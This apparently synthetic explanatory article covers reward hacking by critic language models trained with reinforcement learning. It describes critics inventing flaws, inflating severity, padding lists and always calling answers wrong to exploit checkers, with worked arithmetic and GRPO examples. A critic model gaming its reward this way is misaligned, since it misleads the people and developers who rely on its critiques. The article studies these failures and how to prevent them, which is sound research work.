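# Reward gaming by critic models paid for each flaw they report

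## What critic models do and how they are rewarded

A critic model is a language model that reads an answer and reports what is wrong with it. The answer usually comes from another model, the generator, and may be a computer program, a proof, a summary or a long report. The critic's output, called a critique, contains one or more claimed flaws, each stating a single problem. Some critics also give a verdict, which is either a score or an overall decision that the answer is right or wrong. People use critiques to decide how far to trust an answer, and developers use them to train generators. Critiques are less useful for both purposes when the critic reports problems that do not exist. Reinforcement learning, a common way of making critics better, can also make them report such false problems more often.

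### Why developers train critics

Companies shape chatbots' behaviour largely through reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which people compare answers and mark the better one. This works as long as people can tell which answer is better. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) warns that hardly anyone can spot every bug in a codebase or every factual error in a long essay, so a model may learn to write answers that look good but contain errors raters systematically miss. OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024) adds that ChatGPT's mistakes were becoming subtler as it became more accurate, which made them harder for raters to catch.

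Checking is also slow. McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, paid contractors with a median of five years of Python experience to review code written by ChatGPT. A review took around fifty minutes, even though most of the snippets were short. Meanwhile, according to the GitHub figures in *CodeReviewBench* (2026), pull requests (proposed changes to a codebase) rose 23% in 2025, but review comments rose 0.35%.

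A cheaper model may not be able to check critiques reliably. In *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked three models to decide whether critiques were sound, and compared their decisions with labels on 49 examples. Gemini 2.5 Pro matched the labels 73% of the time, GPT-5 mini 49% and GPT-4o mini 27%, where random guessing would match about 50%. The sample is tiny and newer models would probably do better, but the results show that a model can be much worse at checking a critique than its fluency would suggest.

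The argument for critics is that verifying a bug is easier than finding one, as *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022) points out. If a critic does the finding, a person only has to look where it points. This holds best for claims that are true. To refute a false claim about an obscure interaction between two parts of a program, the reader may have to understand both parts, which is the work the critic was supposed to save. Code comes with tests that someone can run, but *CodeReviewBench* observes that review comments do not.

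### One function, four claims

The Python function below should return the mean of all ratings at or above a minimum.

```python
def mean_rating(ratings, minimum):
    """Mean of all ratings at or above minimum."""
    total = 0
    n = 0
    for r in ratings:
        if r > minimum:
            total += r
            n += 1
    print(total, n)
    return total / n if n else None
```

It has one bug. Line 6 has `>` where the description calls for `>=`, so ratings equal to the minimum drop out. Given the ratings 3, 4 and 5 and a minimum of 3, the function returns 4.5 when it should return 4. Line 9 is a leftover from debugging, untidy but with no effect on the result. Suppose a critic returns a critique with these four claims:

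- Line 6 leaves out ratings equal to the minimum. Use `>=`.
- The variable name `n` is uninformative. Call it `count`.
- The function crashes with a division by zero when no rating qualifies.
- The `print` on line 9 exposes confidential user data and is a critical security hole.

The claim about line 6 is real, and it matters. The complaint about the name is a nitpick, a claimed flaw that is true but too small to matter for the review's purpose. In a review of coding style, the same complaint might be exactly what the author wanted to hear about. The division by zero is an invented flaw, because line 10 returns `None` when `n` is zero. Papers often call such a claim "hallucinated", and the form that McAleese and colleagues gave their raters has separate questions about a "FAKE PROBLEM" and a "NITPICK". The claim about the `print` is severity inflation, because the line should be removed but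 prints only a sum and a count. McAleese and colleagues concede that their own critic, CriticGPT, sometimes overstates in this way.

Precision is the share of claimed flaws that are real. Here it is three out of four, since the complaints about the name and the `print` are both true, or one out of four if only flaws that change the function's result count. Recall is the share of the answer's real flaws that the critic reports, and this critique's recall is 1 either way. If the critic had stopped after line 6, its precision would have been 1, and its recall would have been 1/3 if the name and the `print` count as real flaws and 1 if they don't. Two papers can therefore report very different figures for the same critique. Neither measure reflects the overstatement.

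If line 6 of the same function used `>=` and the `print` were deleted, the function would be a clean answer, meaning one known to contain no flaw that matters. If a tester deliberately changed `>=` to `>` in that clean version, the bug would be a planted flaw, and the tester would know that a good critic should flag line 6.

### Critics trained by imitation

Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI trained early critic models without rewarding them for finding flaws. They hired labelers to critique summaries that each covered one aspect of a short text, then fine-tuned models to predict those critiques. Labelers who saw eight model-written critiques of a summary found about 50% more flaws than labelers who saw none.

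That figure doesn't show whether the helped labelers were accepting false claims. To find out, the researchers had people write deliberately misleading summaries and record the flaw they had hidden. Helped labelers found the hidden flaw 45% of the time, compared with 27% for labelers without help. The people who wrote the summaries judged 71% of the helped labelers' critiques valid, and 73% of the critiques from labelers without help. So the help led labelers to make more claims with almost no loss of precision, though a person chose which of the model's suggestions to keep.

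The critic could still invent flaws. Saunders and colleagues had the model write a critique whether or not the summary had anything wrong with it, and used a separate score to decide when asking for one made sense. A critic that has to criticise a perfect answer can only invent a flaw or quibble. The researchers also warned that a misleading critique of a good answer may look just like a good critique of a poor one, a problem every later reward rule has to deal with in some way.

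Imitation limited the trouble, since, as Saunders and colleagues note, a model trained only on human examples is unlikely to write critiques that no labeler would have written. It also limited the benefit, because on the summaries their models were better at recognizing that an answer was flawed than at stating the flaw, and the gap did not shrink in larger models. A developer who wants the critic to state more of the flaws it can detect has reason to try rewarding it for doing so.

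### How reward changes a critic

Reinforcement learning needs no human critique to copy. The training program samples several critiques of the same answer, a checker scores each one, and an update to the critic's parameters makes the higher-scoring critiques likelier and the lower-scoring ones less likely. The checker is whatever decides if a claimed flaw earns reward: a person, a model, a test or a stored label. Wang and colleagues use a common version, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which compares each critique's reward $R_i$ with the rest of its group:

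$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma}$$

Here $\bar{R}$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training raises the critique's probability if $A_i$ is positive and lowers it if $A_i$ is negative.

If a checker gives one point per claim without testing any, four sampled critiques of `mean_rating` with one, one, two and four claims receive rewards of 1, 1, 2 and 4. The average reward is 2 and the standard deviation is about 1.22, so the values of $A_i$ are −0.82, −0.82, 0 and +1.63. The four-claim critique from the example has the highest value. GRPO applies the same $A_i$ to every token (a word or piece of a word) in a critique, so it reinforces the false claim about division by zero as strongly as the true claim about line 6. The method also caps the size of each update and penalises drift away from the starting model, but neither the cap nor the penalty depends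 on whether a claim is true.

Nothing in this procedure requires the critic to intend to deceive, or even to know that line 10 guards against the division. If a misreading scores well, training makes it more likely, just as it would a correct reading, and over thousands of updates the critic accumulates the habits the checker rewards. This is called reward hacking, which means raising the measured reward without doing better at the intended task. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes it as an agent finding flaws in the reward and exploiting shortcuts, which sounds deliberate, though selection alone can produce it.

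The effect also appears outside criticism. In *Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), models that answered questions about charts earned reward only for the format of their answers. Their reward grew 4.7-fold, while their accuracy grew 1.1-fold. When training a critic model, Wang and colleagues at first rewarded the share of a human reviewer's points that the model's critique also made. The model began to produce far too many points, and its benchmark scores fell while its training reward rose.

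A critic can also report false flaws for reasons other than gaming. *SWR-Bench* (2025), a benchmark for automated code review, traces most false alarms to missing context and ignorance of a project's conventions. A high rate of invented flaws is therefore weak evidence of gaming by itself, but the evidence is much stronger if the rate rises along with the reward during training.

### Five things a critic can earn reward for

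*Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025), a survey of how language models learn from rewards, lists people, trained models, fixed rules, stored knowledge and software tools as sources of reward. For critics, it is more useful to classify rewards by what earns them, because that determines the penalty for a false claim.

| What earns the reward | Who or what is the checker | What a false claim costs |
|---|---|---|
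| Matching known flaws | A stored list of flaws, often with a model to compare the wording | Nothing if only matches count; part of the score if unmatched claims lower it |
| The right verdict | A stored label, such as "correct" or "incorrect" | Nothing, unless it comes with a wrong verdict |
| Approval by raters | People, or a model trained to predict their ratings | Whatever raters take off when they notice; nothing when they miss it |
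| Confirmation by an outside test | A program that runs the code or otherwise tests the claim | The reward for that claim; more only if the rule also subtracts points |
| Winning over a judge | A judge, usually a weaker model, that reads an exchange between models and picks a winner | Possibly the whole contest if an opponent exposes it; nothing if the judge believes it |

Each rule treats the division-by-zero claim differently. A stored list for `mean_rating` would contain the bug on line 6, and a rule that counts only matches gives the critique full marks with or without the false claim. Under a rule that rewards correct verdicts, the verdict "incorrect" is still right because of line 6, but on a clean version of the function the same claim could lead the critic to a wrong verdict and no reward. A hurried rater may see a division by `n` and agree with the claim. An outside test refutes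 it, since calling the function with an empty list returns `None` and raises no error. Before a judge, the opposing model can point to line 10, but the outcome then depends on whether the judge can follow the point.

Developers know about some of these gaps. *Sphinx* (2026), which trains models to review code, scores each review against a checklist drawn from a reference review. Longer reviews tend to satisfy more checklist items, so the reward also penalizes length. In *RLAC* (2025), the critic proposes a specific way an answer might fail and an external validator checks the proposal, so the decision doesn't depend on anyone's impression of the critique.

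Projects also combine rules. Wang and colleagues give a critic one point for choosing the better of two answers, plus a bonus if its critique agrees closely enough with a human one. They found that checking the choice alone missed too many flawed critiques. When they examined existing models, 26% of Gemini 2.5 Pro's correct choices came with one. With only two answers to choose from, a critic can be right quite often for bad reasons. The bonus reduces this problem by lowering the relative reward for unsound reasoning, but it requires human critiques for comparison, which are expensive. Under any of the rules, whether an invented flaw raises the critic's reward on average depends on how often the checker accepts it and how large the penalty is when the checker rejects it.

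## When an invented flaw pays: the arithmetic

A simple mathematical model shows how often a checker must accept invented flaws before inventing them raises the critic's expected reward. The model is an illustration and doesn't describe any particular training run. It treats each claim separately and gives the checker fixed error rates, and both assumptions fail in practice.

### The reporting threshold

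Take one claim that a critic could put in its critique or leave out. Let $p$ be the probability, given everything the critic can tell about the answer, that the claim is real. The checker accepts real flaws at rate $t$ and false ones at rate $f$. An accepted claim earns $b$, a rejected claim costs $c$, and leaving the claim out earns nothing. The chance that the checker accepts the claim is

$$a = pt + (1-p)f$$

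and the average reward for reporting it is $ab - (1-a)c$. That is positive when

$$a > \frac{c}{b+c}$$

A pure invention has $p = 0$, so $a = f$, and it pays when $f$ exceeds $c/(b+c)$. The rate $t$ has dropped out. A checker could recognise every real flaw and still make invention profitable. With $b = 1$, a pure invention earns the following on average:

| Cost of a rejected claim, $c$ | Invention pays when $f$ exceeds | $f = 0.1$ | $f = 0.3$ | $f = 0.6$ |
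|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | +0.10 | +0.30 | +0.60 |
| 0.25 | 0.2 | −0.13 | +0.13 | +0.50 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.80 | −0.40 | +0.20 |
| 3 | 0.75 | −2.60 | −1.80 | −0.60 |

If hurried raters accept the false division-by-zero claim about `mean_rating` three times in ten, reporting it raises the critic's expected reward in the first two rows and lowers it in the others.

Some developers set the penalty for an invented flaw at zero. *ProCrit* (2026) trains a critic for a system that detects sarcasm in images with text. Part of the critic's reward depends on whether a second model improves its draft after reading the feedback, and feedback that brings no visible improvement counts as neutral. This is meant to stop the critic from learning to give generic advice, but it also means the critic isn't penalized for a false criticism that changes nothing.

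*Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of automatic checkers that make mistakes, gives a rough idea of how large $f$ might be. One language model, checking solutions to maths problems, accepted 33.6% of the wrong ones and rejected 16.2% of the right ones, so $f$ was about 0.34 and $t$ about 0.84. Another checker, AceMath-7B-RM, accepted only 2.0% of wrong solutions but rejected 39.2% of right ones. Both checked solutions, not claimed flaws, so the rates are only a rough guide to what a critic would face. At $c = 0.25$, an invented flaw would gain reward on average with the first checker and lose it with the second.

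Researchers who study noisy checkers often combine the two rates into Youden's index, $J = t - f$. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) predicts that, if the checker's errors are random, training improves accuracy when $J$ is above zero, leaves it unchanged at zero and lowers it below zero. A checker with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$ is good by that standard, but it rewards pure invention at $c = 0.25$. The prediction is for models that give one answer per problem, so a wrong answer replaces a right one. Every answer then has at least probability $f$ of being accepted, and, as Gupta and Joshi explain, subtracting the group's average reward removes that common part. A critic, however, can add a false claim to a true one and be rewarded for both. Because some critiques contain more claims than others, $f$ doesn't cancel.

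### Penalties that are too high

Raising $c$ discourages inventions, but it also discourages true claims that the critic isn't sure of. Take the checker with $t = 0.9$ and $f = 0.3$ and set $c = 3$, so that the threshold is 0.75. A claim that the critic holds at 60% confidence has

$$a = 0.6 \times 0.9 + 0.4 \times 0.3 = 0.66$$

and loses 0.36 on average. The critic does better by leaving it out, although it is more likely real than not. Solving for $p$ gives the confidence at which reporting starts to pay, as long as $t$ is larger than $f$:

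$$p > \frac{c/(b+c) - f}{t - f}$$

With this checker, the critic gains on average by reporting a flaw if it is more than 75% sure the flaw is real at $c = 3$, or more than 33% sure at $c = 1$. At $c = 0.25$ the threshold is negative, so the critic gains by reporting anything. Above $c = 9$ the critic loses on average even when it is certain of a flaw, because the checker rejects one real flaw in ten and the penalty for that rejection exceeds the reward for the other nine. Only penalties between about 0.43 and 9 deter pure inventions while still rewarding the critic for reporting flaws it is certain of. With AceMath-7B-RM's error rates, the upper limit would be about 1.6.

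The same calculation applies to exams that deduct marks for wrong answers. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) cites India's JEE and earlier versions of the American SAT among its examples, and proposes similar scoring for language models. It shows that if a right answer earns one point and a wrong answer or "I don't know" earns zero, "I don't know" is never the best response, however unsure the model is. If a wrong answer instead loses $\tau/(1-\tau)$ points, answering raises the expected score only when the model's confidence is above $\tau$. This is the reporting threshold for a perfect checker, with $t = 1$, $f = 0$ and $b = 1$. By the paper's formula, a threshold of 75% requires a penalty of 3 points, although its list of examples gives 2. The proposal also puts the threshold in the prompt, so that one model can learn to be cautious or forthcoming as instructed.

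Whether 75% is too strict depends on who reads the critique. If reporting a real flaw gives the reader a benefit $v$ and a false alarm does harm $w$, a claim is worth reporting when $p$ exceeds $w/(v+w)$. For a security bug where the benefit is ten times the harm, the threshold is 1/11, or about 9%. A critic trained at $c = 3$ would withhold most of the warnings this reader would want.

Critics can also become worse at catching errors even when false claims carry no steep penalty. *From Faithfulness to Correctness* (2025) trained models to label the sentences of an answer as correct or incorrect, and measured them by F1, a score that combines precision and recall. F1 on the incorrect sentences rose steadily only in the version that received an extra reward for catching an incorrect sentence and an extra penalty for missing one. It fell during training in the two versions without these terms.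 F1 can't show whether those two versions missed more errors or raised more false alarms, but the comparison suggests that developers may have to reward reported flaws separately, which brings back the incentive to invent them.

### Padding the list

Some rules give a single reward if any claim in a critique matches the flaw the checker has on record. Suppose each claim has a 0.2 chance of matching it, independently of the others. A critique with $n$ claims then earns the reward with probability $1 - 0.8^n$, which is 20% for one claim, 67% for five and 89% for ten. If extra claims carry no penalty, the critic can always raise its expected reward by adding another.

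A small penalty for each claim, right or wrong, limits how many are worth making. The $n$th claim raises the chance of success by $0.2 \times 0.8^{n-1}$, which is 0.052 for the seventh claim and 0.042 for the eighth. With a penalty of 0.05 per claim, the best list therefore has seven claims and earns 0.44 on average. That is shorter than ten, but the reader still has to go through seven claims to find the one that matters, which may not be among them.

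To get a single claim, the developer would have to set the charge between 0.16 and 0.2. Above 0.2, the critic does best by reporting nothing. The right charge also changes as the critic improves. If each claim had a 0.5 chance of hitting the flaw, the same charge of 0.05 would stop the list at four claims, and a charge of 0.2 would stop it at two.

This calculation predicts the over-long critiques that Wang and colleagues got when they rewarded recall alone. They switched to F1, which falls when a critique contains unmatched points, but later in training the critic began padding its critiques by repeating identical criticisms. Its outputs became excessively long and its reward for critique quality rose, while its choices between answers got worse. Wang and colleagues don't work through the mechanism, but naive counting would produce this result. Suppose the human critique makes two points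 and the critic makes three, one of which matches. Precision is 1/3, recall is 1/2 and F1 is 0.4. If the critic states the matching point four times and the comparison counts each copy, precision rises to 4/6 and F1 to 0.57, which passes their 0.5 threshold for reward. They dealt with the repetition by telling the model that compares critiques to check for it first.

### Paying by claimed severity

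Paying more for serious flaws can reward exaggeration, because the critic often states the severity itself. Suppose an accepted claim adds its stated severity, from 1 to 5, to the critic's reward, and a rejected claim subtracts 1. The leftover `print` in `mean_rating` is a real flaw of severity 1. If the checker accepts it nine times in ten, reporting it truthfully earns $0.9 - 0.1 = 0.8$ on average. If the checker only judges whether the line should be removed, reporting the same line as a critical security hole of severity 5 earns $4.5 - 0.1 = 4.4$.

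Even if the checker also questions the severity, overstating still earns more than the truth when the checker accepts the severity-5 version more than 30% of the time. Scaling the reward by severity also lowers the acceptance rate above which a pure invention earns a positive expected reward. For a claim of severity $s$, that threshold falls from $c/(b+c)$ to $c/(sb+c)$, which at severity 5 is 1/6 instead of 1/2. If the penalty also grows with the stated severity, so that a rejected severity-5 claim loses 5, the threshold for inventions returns to 1/2, and overstating the `print` earns more than the truth only if the checker accepts it more than 58% of the time.

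Comparing the critic's stated severity with a known one removes the reward for exaggeration. In *DeepSeekMath-V2*, Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) trained a critic to score mathematical proofs: 1 if the proof is complete and rigorous, 0.5 if it has minor errors, and 0 if it has a fatal one. The critic's reward is one minus the distance between its score and an expert's. It gets 0.5 instead of 1 if it treats a minor error as fatal or a fatal error as minor. This rule applies only to the score, so the critic could still describe a small gap in alarming words without losing reward, as long as it gives the proof 0.5.

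### When almost every training answer is flawed

Shao and colleagues point out a more serious gap in this rule. When a proof is flawed, the critic can earn full reward by predicting the right score, even if the problems it lists don't exist. Inventing a flaw in a sound proof is riskier, because the critic loses reward if the invented flaw leads it to lower the score. How often the rule punishes invented flaws therefore depends on how many of the training proofs are sound.

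Let $m$ be the share of flawed answers in the training set, and suppose a correct verdict earns 1. A critic that calls every answer incorrect earns $m$. Compare it with a critic that examines each answer, recognises 80% of the flawed ones and correctly passes 90% of the clean ones:

| Share of flawed answers | Critic that examines the answers | Critic that always says "incorrect" | Chance that an answer is flawed when the first critic finds nothing |
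|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.85 | 0.50 | 18% |
| 80% | 0.82 | 0.80 | 47% |
| 95% | 0.81 | 0.95 | 81% |

Calling every answer flawed earns the higher reward once more than about 82% of the answers are flawed. The last column shows why even a capable critic would drift toward doing this. In a training set where 95% of the answers are flawed, an answer in which the critic finds nothing is still probably flawed, so "incorrect" is the better verdict. If the format then requires the critic to name a problem, it has to make one up, and the reward reinforces the habit. When all the answers are flawed, the verdict reward never penalizes it.

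A developer can create such a training set innocently, because someone who wants a critic to find errors will naturally collect answers that contain them. *ReCrit* (2026) shows one way to penalize false alarms. Its reward compares an answer before and after a round of criticism. It gives the largest reward for turning a wrong answer into a right one, a smaller reward for leaving a right answer right, and the largest penalty for turning a right answer into a wrong one. But that penalty can only take effect if a fair number of the initial answers are right.

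### Asking the critic how sure it is

A threshold forces an all-or-nothing choice on the critic. The alternative is to have it state a confidence $q$ with each claim and to score the confidence. Statisticians call a scoring rule proper if a forecaster does best, on average, by stating the true probability. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, apply the idea to language models through the Brier score, which is the squared distance between $q$ and the outcome (1 for true, 0 for false). If the true probability is $p$, the average penalty is

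$$p(1-q)^2 + (1-p)q^2 = (q-p)^2 + p(1-p)$$

The second term doesn't depend on $q$, so the penalty is smallest at $q = p$. Exaggerating and hedging both cost reward.

Many scoring rules that look reasonable lack this property. *ProCrit* gives its critic a reward of $s - 1$ for assigning score $s$ to a right draft and $1 - s$ for assigning it to a wrong one. If the draft is right with probability $r$, the average reward is $(1-s)(1-2r)$. With scores from 0 to 1, the critic does best by assigning 1 when it is 60% sure the draft is right and 0 when it is 40% sure. Training on that term alone would push the critic toward extreme scores even when it is unsure.

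Damani and colleagues give the model one point for a correct answer and subtract the Brier penalty. They prove that the best policy is to give the answer most likely to be correct, with an honest confidence. Not every proper scoring rule has this property. The logarithmic penalty has no upper limit. If it replaces the Brier penalty, an answer with a 50% chance of being right, given with honest confidence, earns $0.5 - 0.69 = -0.19$ on average. The model would do better to deliberately give a wrong answer with 0% confidence, which earns zero.

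In experiments with a 7-billion-parameter model, the combined reward hardly affected accuracy on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Accuracy was 62.1%, compared with 63.0% for ordinary training. The average gap between stated confidence and actual accuracy fell from 0.37 to 0.03. On six other datasets, the gap was 0.21 with the combined reward, compared with 0.46 after ordinary training and 0.40 before any training.

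Those tasks ask for exactly one answer, whereas a critic chooses how many claims to make. If each claim earned one point for acceptance minus the Brier penalty, a claim honestly labelled with probability $p$ would earn $p^2$ on average with a perfect checker. This is positive for every $p$ above zero, so the critic would still gain by listing unlikely flaws, though it would label them as unlikely. Subtracting a fixed 0.25 points per claim would stop it from reporting anything below 50%.

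An imperfect checker causes a problem that no scoring rule can solve, because the critic learns to predict $a$, the probability that the checker accepts the claim, rather than $p$, the probability that the flaw is real. With $f = 0.3$, a purely invented flaw labelled "30% confident" is perfectly calibrated to the checker's verdicts and earns 0.09.

### How group comparison magnifies small payments

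These averages are in units of raw reward, but GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation, which removes the scale. Suppose seven of eight critiques earn 0.50 and the eighth earns 0.51 because an invented claim added a small bonus. The eighth gets $A_i = +2.65$ and the others get −0.38. These values would be the same if the bonus had been a whole point. *Dual-Channel Robust Group-Relative Policy Optimization via Advantage and Sequence-Weight Estimation* (2026) gives the upper limit on the advantage in a group of $G$ as $\sqrt{G-1}$, which is 2.65 for eight, so a critique that scores above seven tied ones gets the largest possible advantage, however small its lead. *When Rewards Depend on the Group, GRPO Plays a Tournament* (2026) notes that in a group of two, only the sign of the reward difference matters.

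*Many Right Answers, One Training Example* (Li, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem in models that recommend films, books and music. When each recommendation was rewarded by the share of forum users who had suggested it, one named by a single user in 40 could get the same advantage as one named by all 40. The paper describes this fortyfold magnification as a worst case. One training run with this reward diverged, but another did well once the length of the lists was controlled.

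The effect is strongest when the critiques would otherwise earn equal rewards. If half of a group earned 1 for the verdict and half earned 0, a bonus of 0.01 would change $A_i$ by only about 0.02. Late in training, though, a good critic may get the verdict right in all eight samples, and then any small bonus for longer or more alarming critiques determines the whole update.

Dividing by the standard deviation also changes the effect of the penalty. Suppose seven critiques of a clean answer report nothing and the eighth invents a flaw. The invention gets +2.65 if the checker accepts it and −2.65 if the checker rejects it, whether $c$ is 0.25 or 3. While inventions are rare, training therefore favours them when $f$ is above 0.5, whatever the size of the penalty. As they become common, the size starts to matter again and the threshold moves back towards $c/(b+c)$. If the penalty is exactly zero,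 however, a rejected invention ties with the critiques that report nothing and causes no update, so the critic learns only from inventions the checker accepts.

Some versions of GRPO don't divide by the standard deviation. *Concise Reasoning via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calculates that leaving out this division makes the update nearly three times smaller when one sample in a group of eight earns 1 and the rest earn 0. With the 0.01 bonus in place of the 1, leaving it out would make the update about 300 times smaller, so the bonus would have very little effect.

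### When the checker's error rates change

The model's weakest assumption is that $f$ is constant. Suppose $c = 1$ and 5% of inventions cite a line number and a plausible failure. The checker accepts 70% of those and 7% of the rest, or about 10% overall. Inventing flaws therefore loses reward on average, but the convincing inventions earn an average of +0.4 each, so training makes them more common and $f$ rises. These figures are made up, but any checker that some phrasings can fool would show the same pattern. Where an opponent can reply to the critic, as in debate, $f$ also depends on the opponent.

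Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026), in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, saw this happen in models that add and subtract decimals. They deliberately broke the checker in several ways. One version accepted wrong answers that were close to the right one. Its false acceptance rate rose to nearly 1 by about step 50, after which almost every answer earned the reward and the models stopped improving. Another accepted anything containing the word "python", and the models learned to write imitation code followed by an arbitrary number. According to Gupta and Joshi, accuracy ended at 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a sound checker. A low false acceptance rate at the start did not prevent collapse, but the models did not exploit a trigger that worked only half the time.

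Models trained against a weak checker don't always exploit it more over time. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) trained three families of models on programming tasks whose tests let some wrong programs through. The share of such programs stayed flat in two families and drifted down in the third. It is hard for a model to learn a general habit from missing tests, since the gap is different in every task. Invented flaws are probably easier to reuse, because a claim like "This may fail on unusual input" fits almost any function, and a checker that accepts it once is likely to accept it again.

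The assumption that claims are independent matters most for padding. If the bug must be on one of five equally likely lines, guessing all five is certain to find it, whereas assuming independence gives a 67% chance. Ten claims that all come from the same misreading are no more likely to hit the bug than one. Judges are not fully independent either. Three independent judges that each accept 30% of inventions would all accept the same one only 2.7% of the time, but Gupta and Joshi cite a study in which nine leading models, used as judges, carried about as much information as two independent votes. A developer who adds judges to lower $f$ will get much less protection than multiplying the rates suggests.

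## Paying for the right verdict or for matches with known flaws

The simplest way to reward a critic is to check only its verdict. A developer needs just one stored label per answer, "correct" or "incorrect", and a line of code that compares it with the verdict. But this doesn't penalize invented flaws when the verdict is right, so developers have added a second model to review the claimed flaws, or compared them with flaws that people had already written down.

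### Rewarding only the verdict

Ruan, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Critique-Coder*, use the verdict rule on its own. Their model reads a programming problem and a proposed program, writes a critique, and puts "True" or "False" in a marked field at the end. If $c$ is this verdict and $c^*$ is the stored label, the reward is

$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c = c^* \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

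The formula doesn't include the claimed flaws. If the label for `mean_rating` is "False", a critique that reports only the imaginary division by zero earns a reward of 1, the same as a critique that points to line 6.

The labels can be wrong too. Ruan and colleagues ran each program on a set of tests and labelled it "True" if it passed more than 80% of them. They chose a threshold below 100% because correct programs sometimes timed out on slow tests. But with 24 tests, the average per problem, a program with a bug can fail four and still be labelled "True". This would happen to `mean_rating` if only four of its tests included a rating equal to the minimum. A critic that found the bug and answered "False" would then get no reward.

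None of this matters much for their purpose, which was to train models to program better, because they used criticism as an exercise and didn't need the critiques afterwards. Replacing 20% of the ordinary training problems with critique problems raised a 4-billion-parameter model's score on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, from 56.6 to 59.0. They didn't measure whether the claimed flaws were real.

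One experiment by Ruan and colleagues does suggest that the model was a poor critic of its own work. It wrote ten solutions to each problem and then 64 critiques of each solution. Choosing the solution with the most "True" verdicts did not improve results. If the verdicts had been somewhat better than chance and their errors independent, 64 votes should have helped. Ruan and colleagues attribute the failure to language models being generally unable to judge their own finished answers, so the failure may not extend to judging code written by other models.

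### A second model that reviews the claimed flaws

Shao and colleagues started from almost the same rule when they trained DeepSeekMath-V2 to check proofs. They collected 17,503 contest problems that require proofs, had a model write the proofs, and asked mathematicians to score a sample of them as 0, 0.5 or 1. A critic that gives a score of $s'$ when the expert's is $s$ earns $1 - |s' - s|$, provided its output has the right format. This rule has the gap described earlier, because the critic can invent reasons for a correct low score and still earn the full reward.

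Their fix was a meta-verifier, a second model that checks whether the flaws a critic reports exist and justify its verdict. To build it, they first trained a critic with the score reward alone. Mathematicians then graded its analyses, again as 0, 0.5 or 1, according to whether the reported problems were real and supported the score. They used reinforcement learning to train the meta-verifier to predict these grades, with the same distance rule as before. The meta-verifier writes out the faults it finds in an analysis before it gives a grade.

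Under the meta-verifier's instructions, an analysis gets 0 if all the defects it reports are unreasonable and 0.5 if only some are. If all of them are reasonable, or if it reports none, it gets 1, reduced to 0.5 if it is badly worded or its score doesn't fit its findings. An analysis that finds no defects therefore passes the check on defects even if the proof is obviously wrong. The meta-verifier addresses only false criticism, so the score reward has to address missed errors.

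The critic's new reward multiplies the parts together:

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \cdot R_{\text{score}} \cdot R_{\text{meta}}$$

Suppose a proof has one minor error, so the expert score is 0.5. With correct formatting and a meta-verifier that makes no mistakes, different analyses would earn the following:

| What the critic reports | Its score | Score reward | Meta-verifier's grade | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
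| The real error | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The real error and one invented flaw | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The real error and ten invented flaws | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| One invented flaw | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

Under the score reward alone, a critic that suspects a minor error but can't find it earns 1 by inventing one and 0.5 by reporting nothing. When the reward is multiplied by the meta-verifier's grade, inventing a flaw beats reporting nothing only if the meta-verifier accepts the invention more than half the time. The protection is weaker on a proof with a fatal error, because a critic that reports nothing and gives the proof a score of 1 earns 0 anyway, so it loses nothing by guessing.

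The table also shows that inventing ten flaws lowers a critic's grade no more than inventing one. A critic whose only claim is invented could raise its grade from 0 to 0.5 by adding a true remark about a small omission. Shao and colleagues don't report either behaviour, but their grading scheme rewards both.

The product also favours short critiques. If a proof has five fatal errors, a critic that gives a score of 0 and reports only the error it is surest of earns 1, the same as a critic that reports all five. If the first critic adds a second claim that is 90% likely to be real, its expected reward falls to 0.95, even though someone who wants to repair the proof would want to hear about that claim.

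With the new reward, the average quality of the critic's analyses on held-out proofs rose from 0.85 to 0.96, while its scores stayed as accurate as before. If each grade was 0, 0.5 or 1, an average of 0.85 means between 15% and 30% of analyses had a fault, and 0.96 means between 4% and 8% did. This is a large improvement, but the meta-verifier did the grading. Training had just rewarded the critic for high grades from that model, so the grades would have risen whether the critic stopped inventing flaws or learned to invent flaws that the meta-verifier accepts. New grades from the mathematicians would have distinguished these two cases. Shao and colleagues also don't give a figure from before the score training, so it isn't clear whether that training made invented flaws more common or merely failed to remove them.

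They also had the generator criticise its own proofs and saw the opposite problem: the generator tended to call a proof correct when the separate critic easily found errors in it. They therefore based 76% of the generator's reward on the proof and 24% on the self-criticism, which they scored with the same product of score accuracy and the meta-verifier's grade. A generator that writes a worthless proof and calls it perfect gets no reward, whereas one that admits the proof's errors gets 0.24.

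In *OmniVerifier-M1*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained critics to judge whether an image matches a description and to show where it goes wrong. They argue against multiplying the rewards for these two tasks, because a wrong verdict makes the product zero, so the critic gets no credit for a good explanation and learns nothing about how to explain. They prove that the training signal for explanations falls in proportion with the critic's accuracy. For a yes-or-no verdict the loss should usually be moderate, since even a guess is right about half the time. But a weak critic that approves nearly every image would almost never practise explaining errors. Treating the verdict and the explanation as separate tasks, each with its own reward, worked better in their experiments.

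### Right choices for the wrong reasons

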